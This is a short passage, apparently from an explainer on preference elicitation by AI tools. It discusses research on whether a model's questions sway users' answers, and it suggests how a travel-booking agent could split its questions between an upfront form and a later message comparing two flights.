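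Questions can also influence the answers. Li and colleagues found no sign that talking with a model changed people's preferences, but they compared groups, so shifts in opposite directions could have canceled out. The experiment in which chatbots discussed people's dilemmas found a temporary shift. One programmer using Aporia would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it after the tool showed that the existing code already had one. That could be useful information or undue influence, depending on whether the old limit was a good idea. Another programmer admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Pre-filled answers on a form can cause the same problems, but everyone sees the same answers, so a slanted default is easier to find and correct.

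A travel agent could reduce these drawbacks by dividing its questions between the two methods. A short form at the start could collect the facts the agent can't find by searching, along with how much it may spend without checking. After the search, the agent could show flights A and B in one message and ask whether saving 16 hours is worth $300. If one flight were both cheaper and faster, the agent wouldn't need to send the message.
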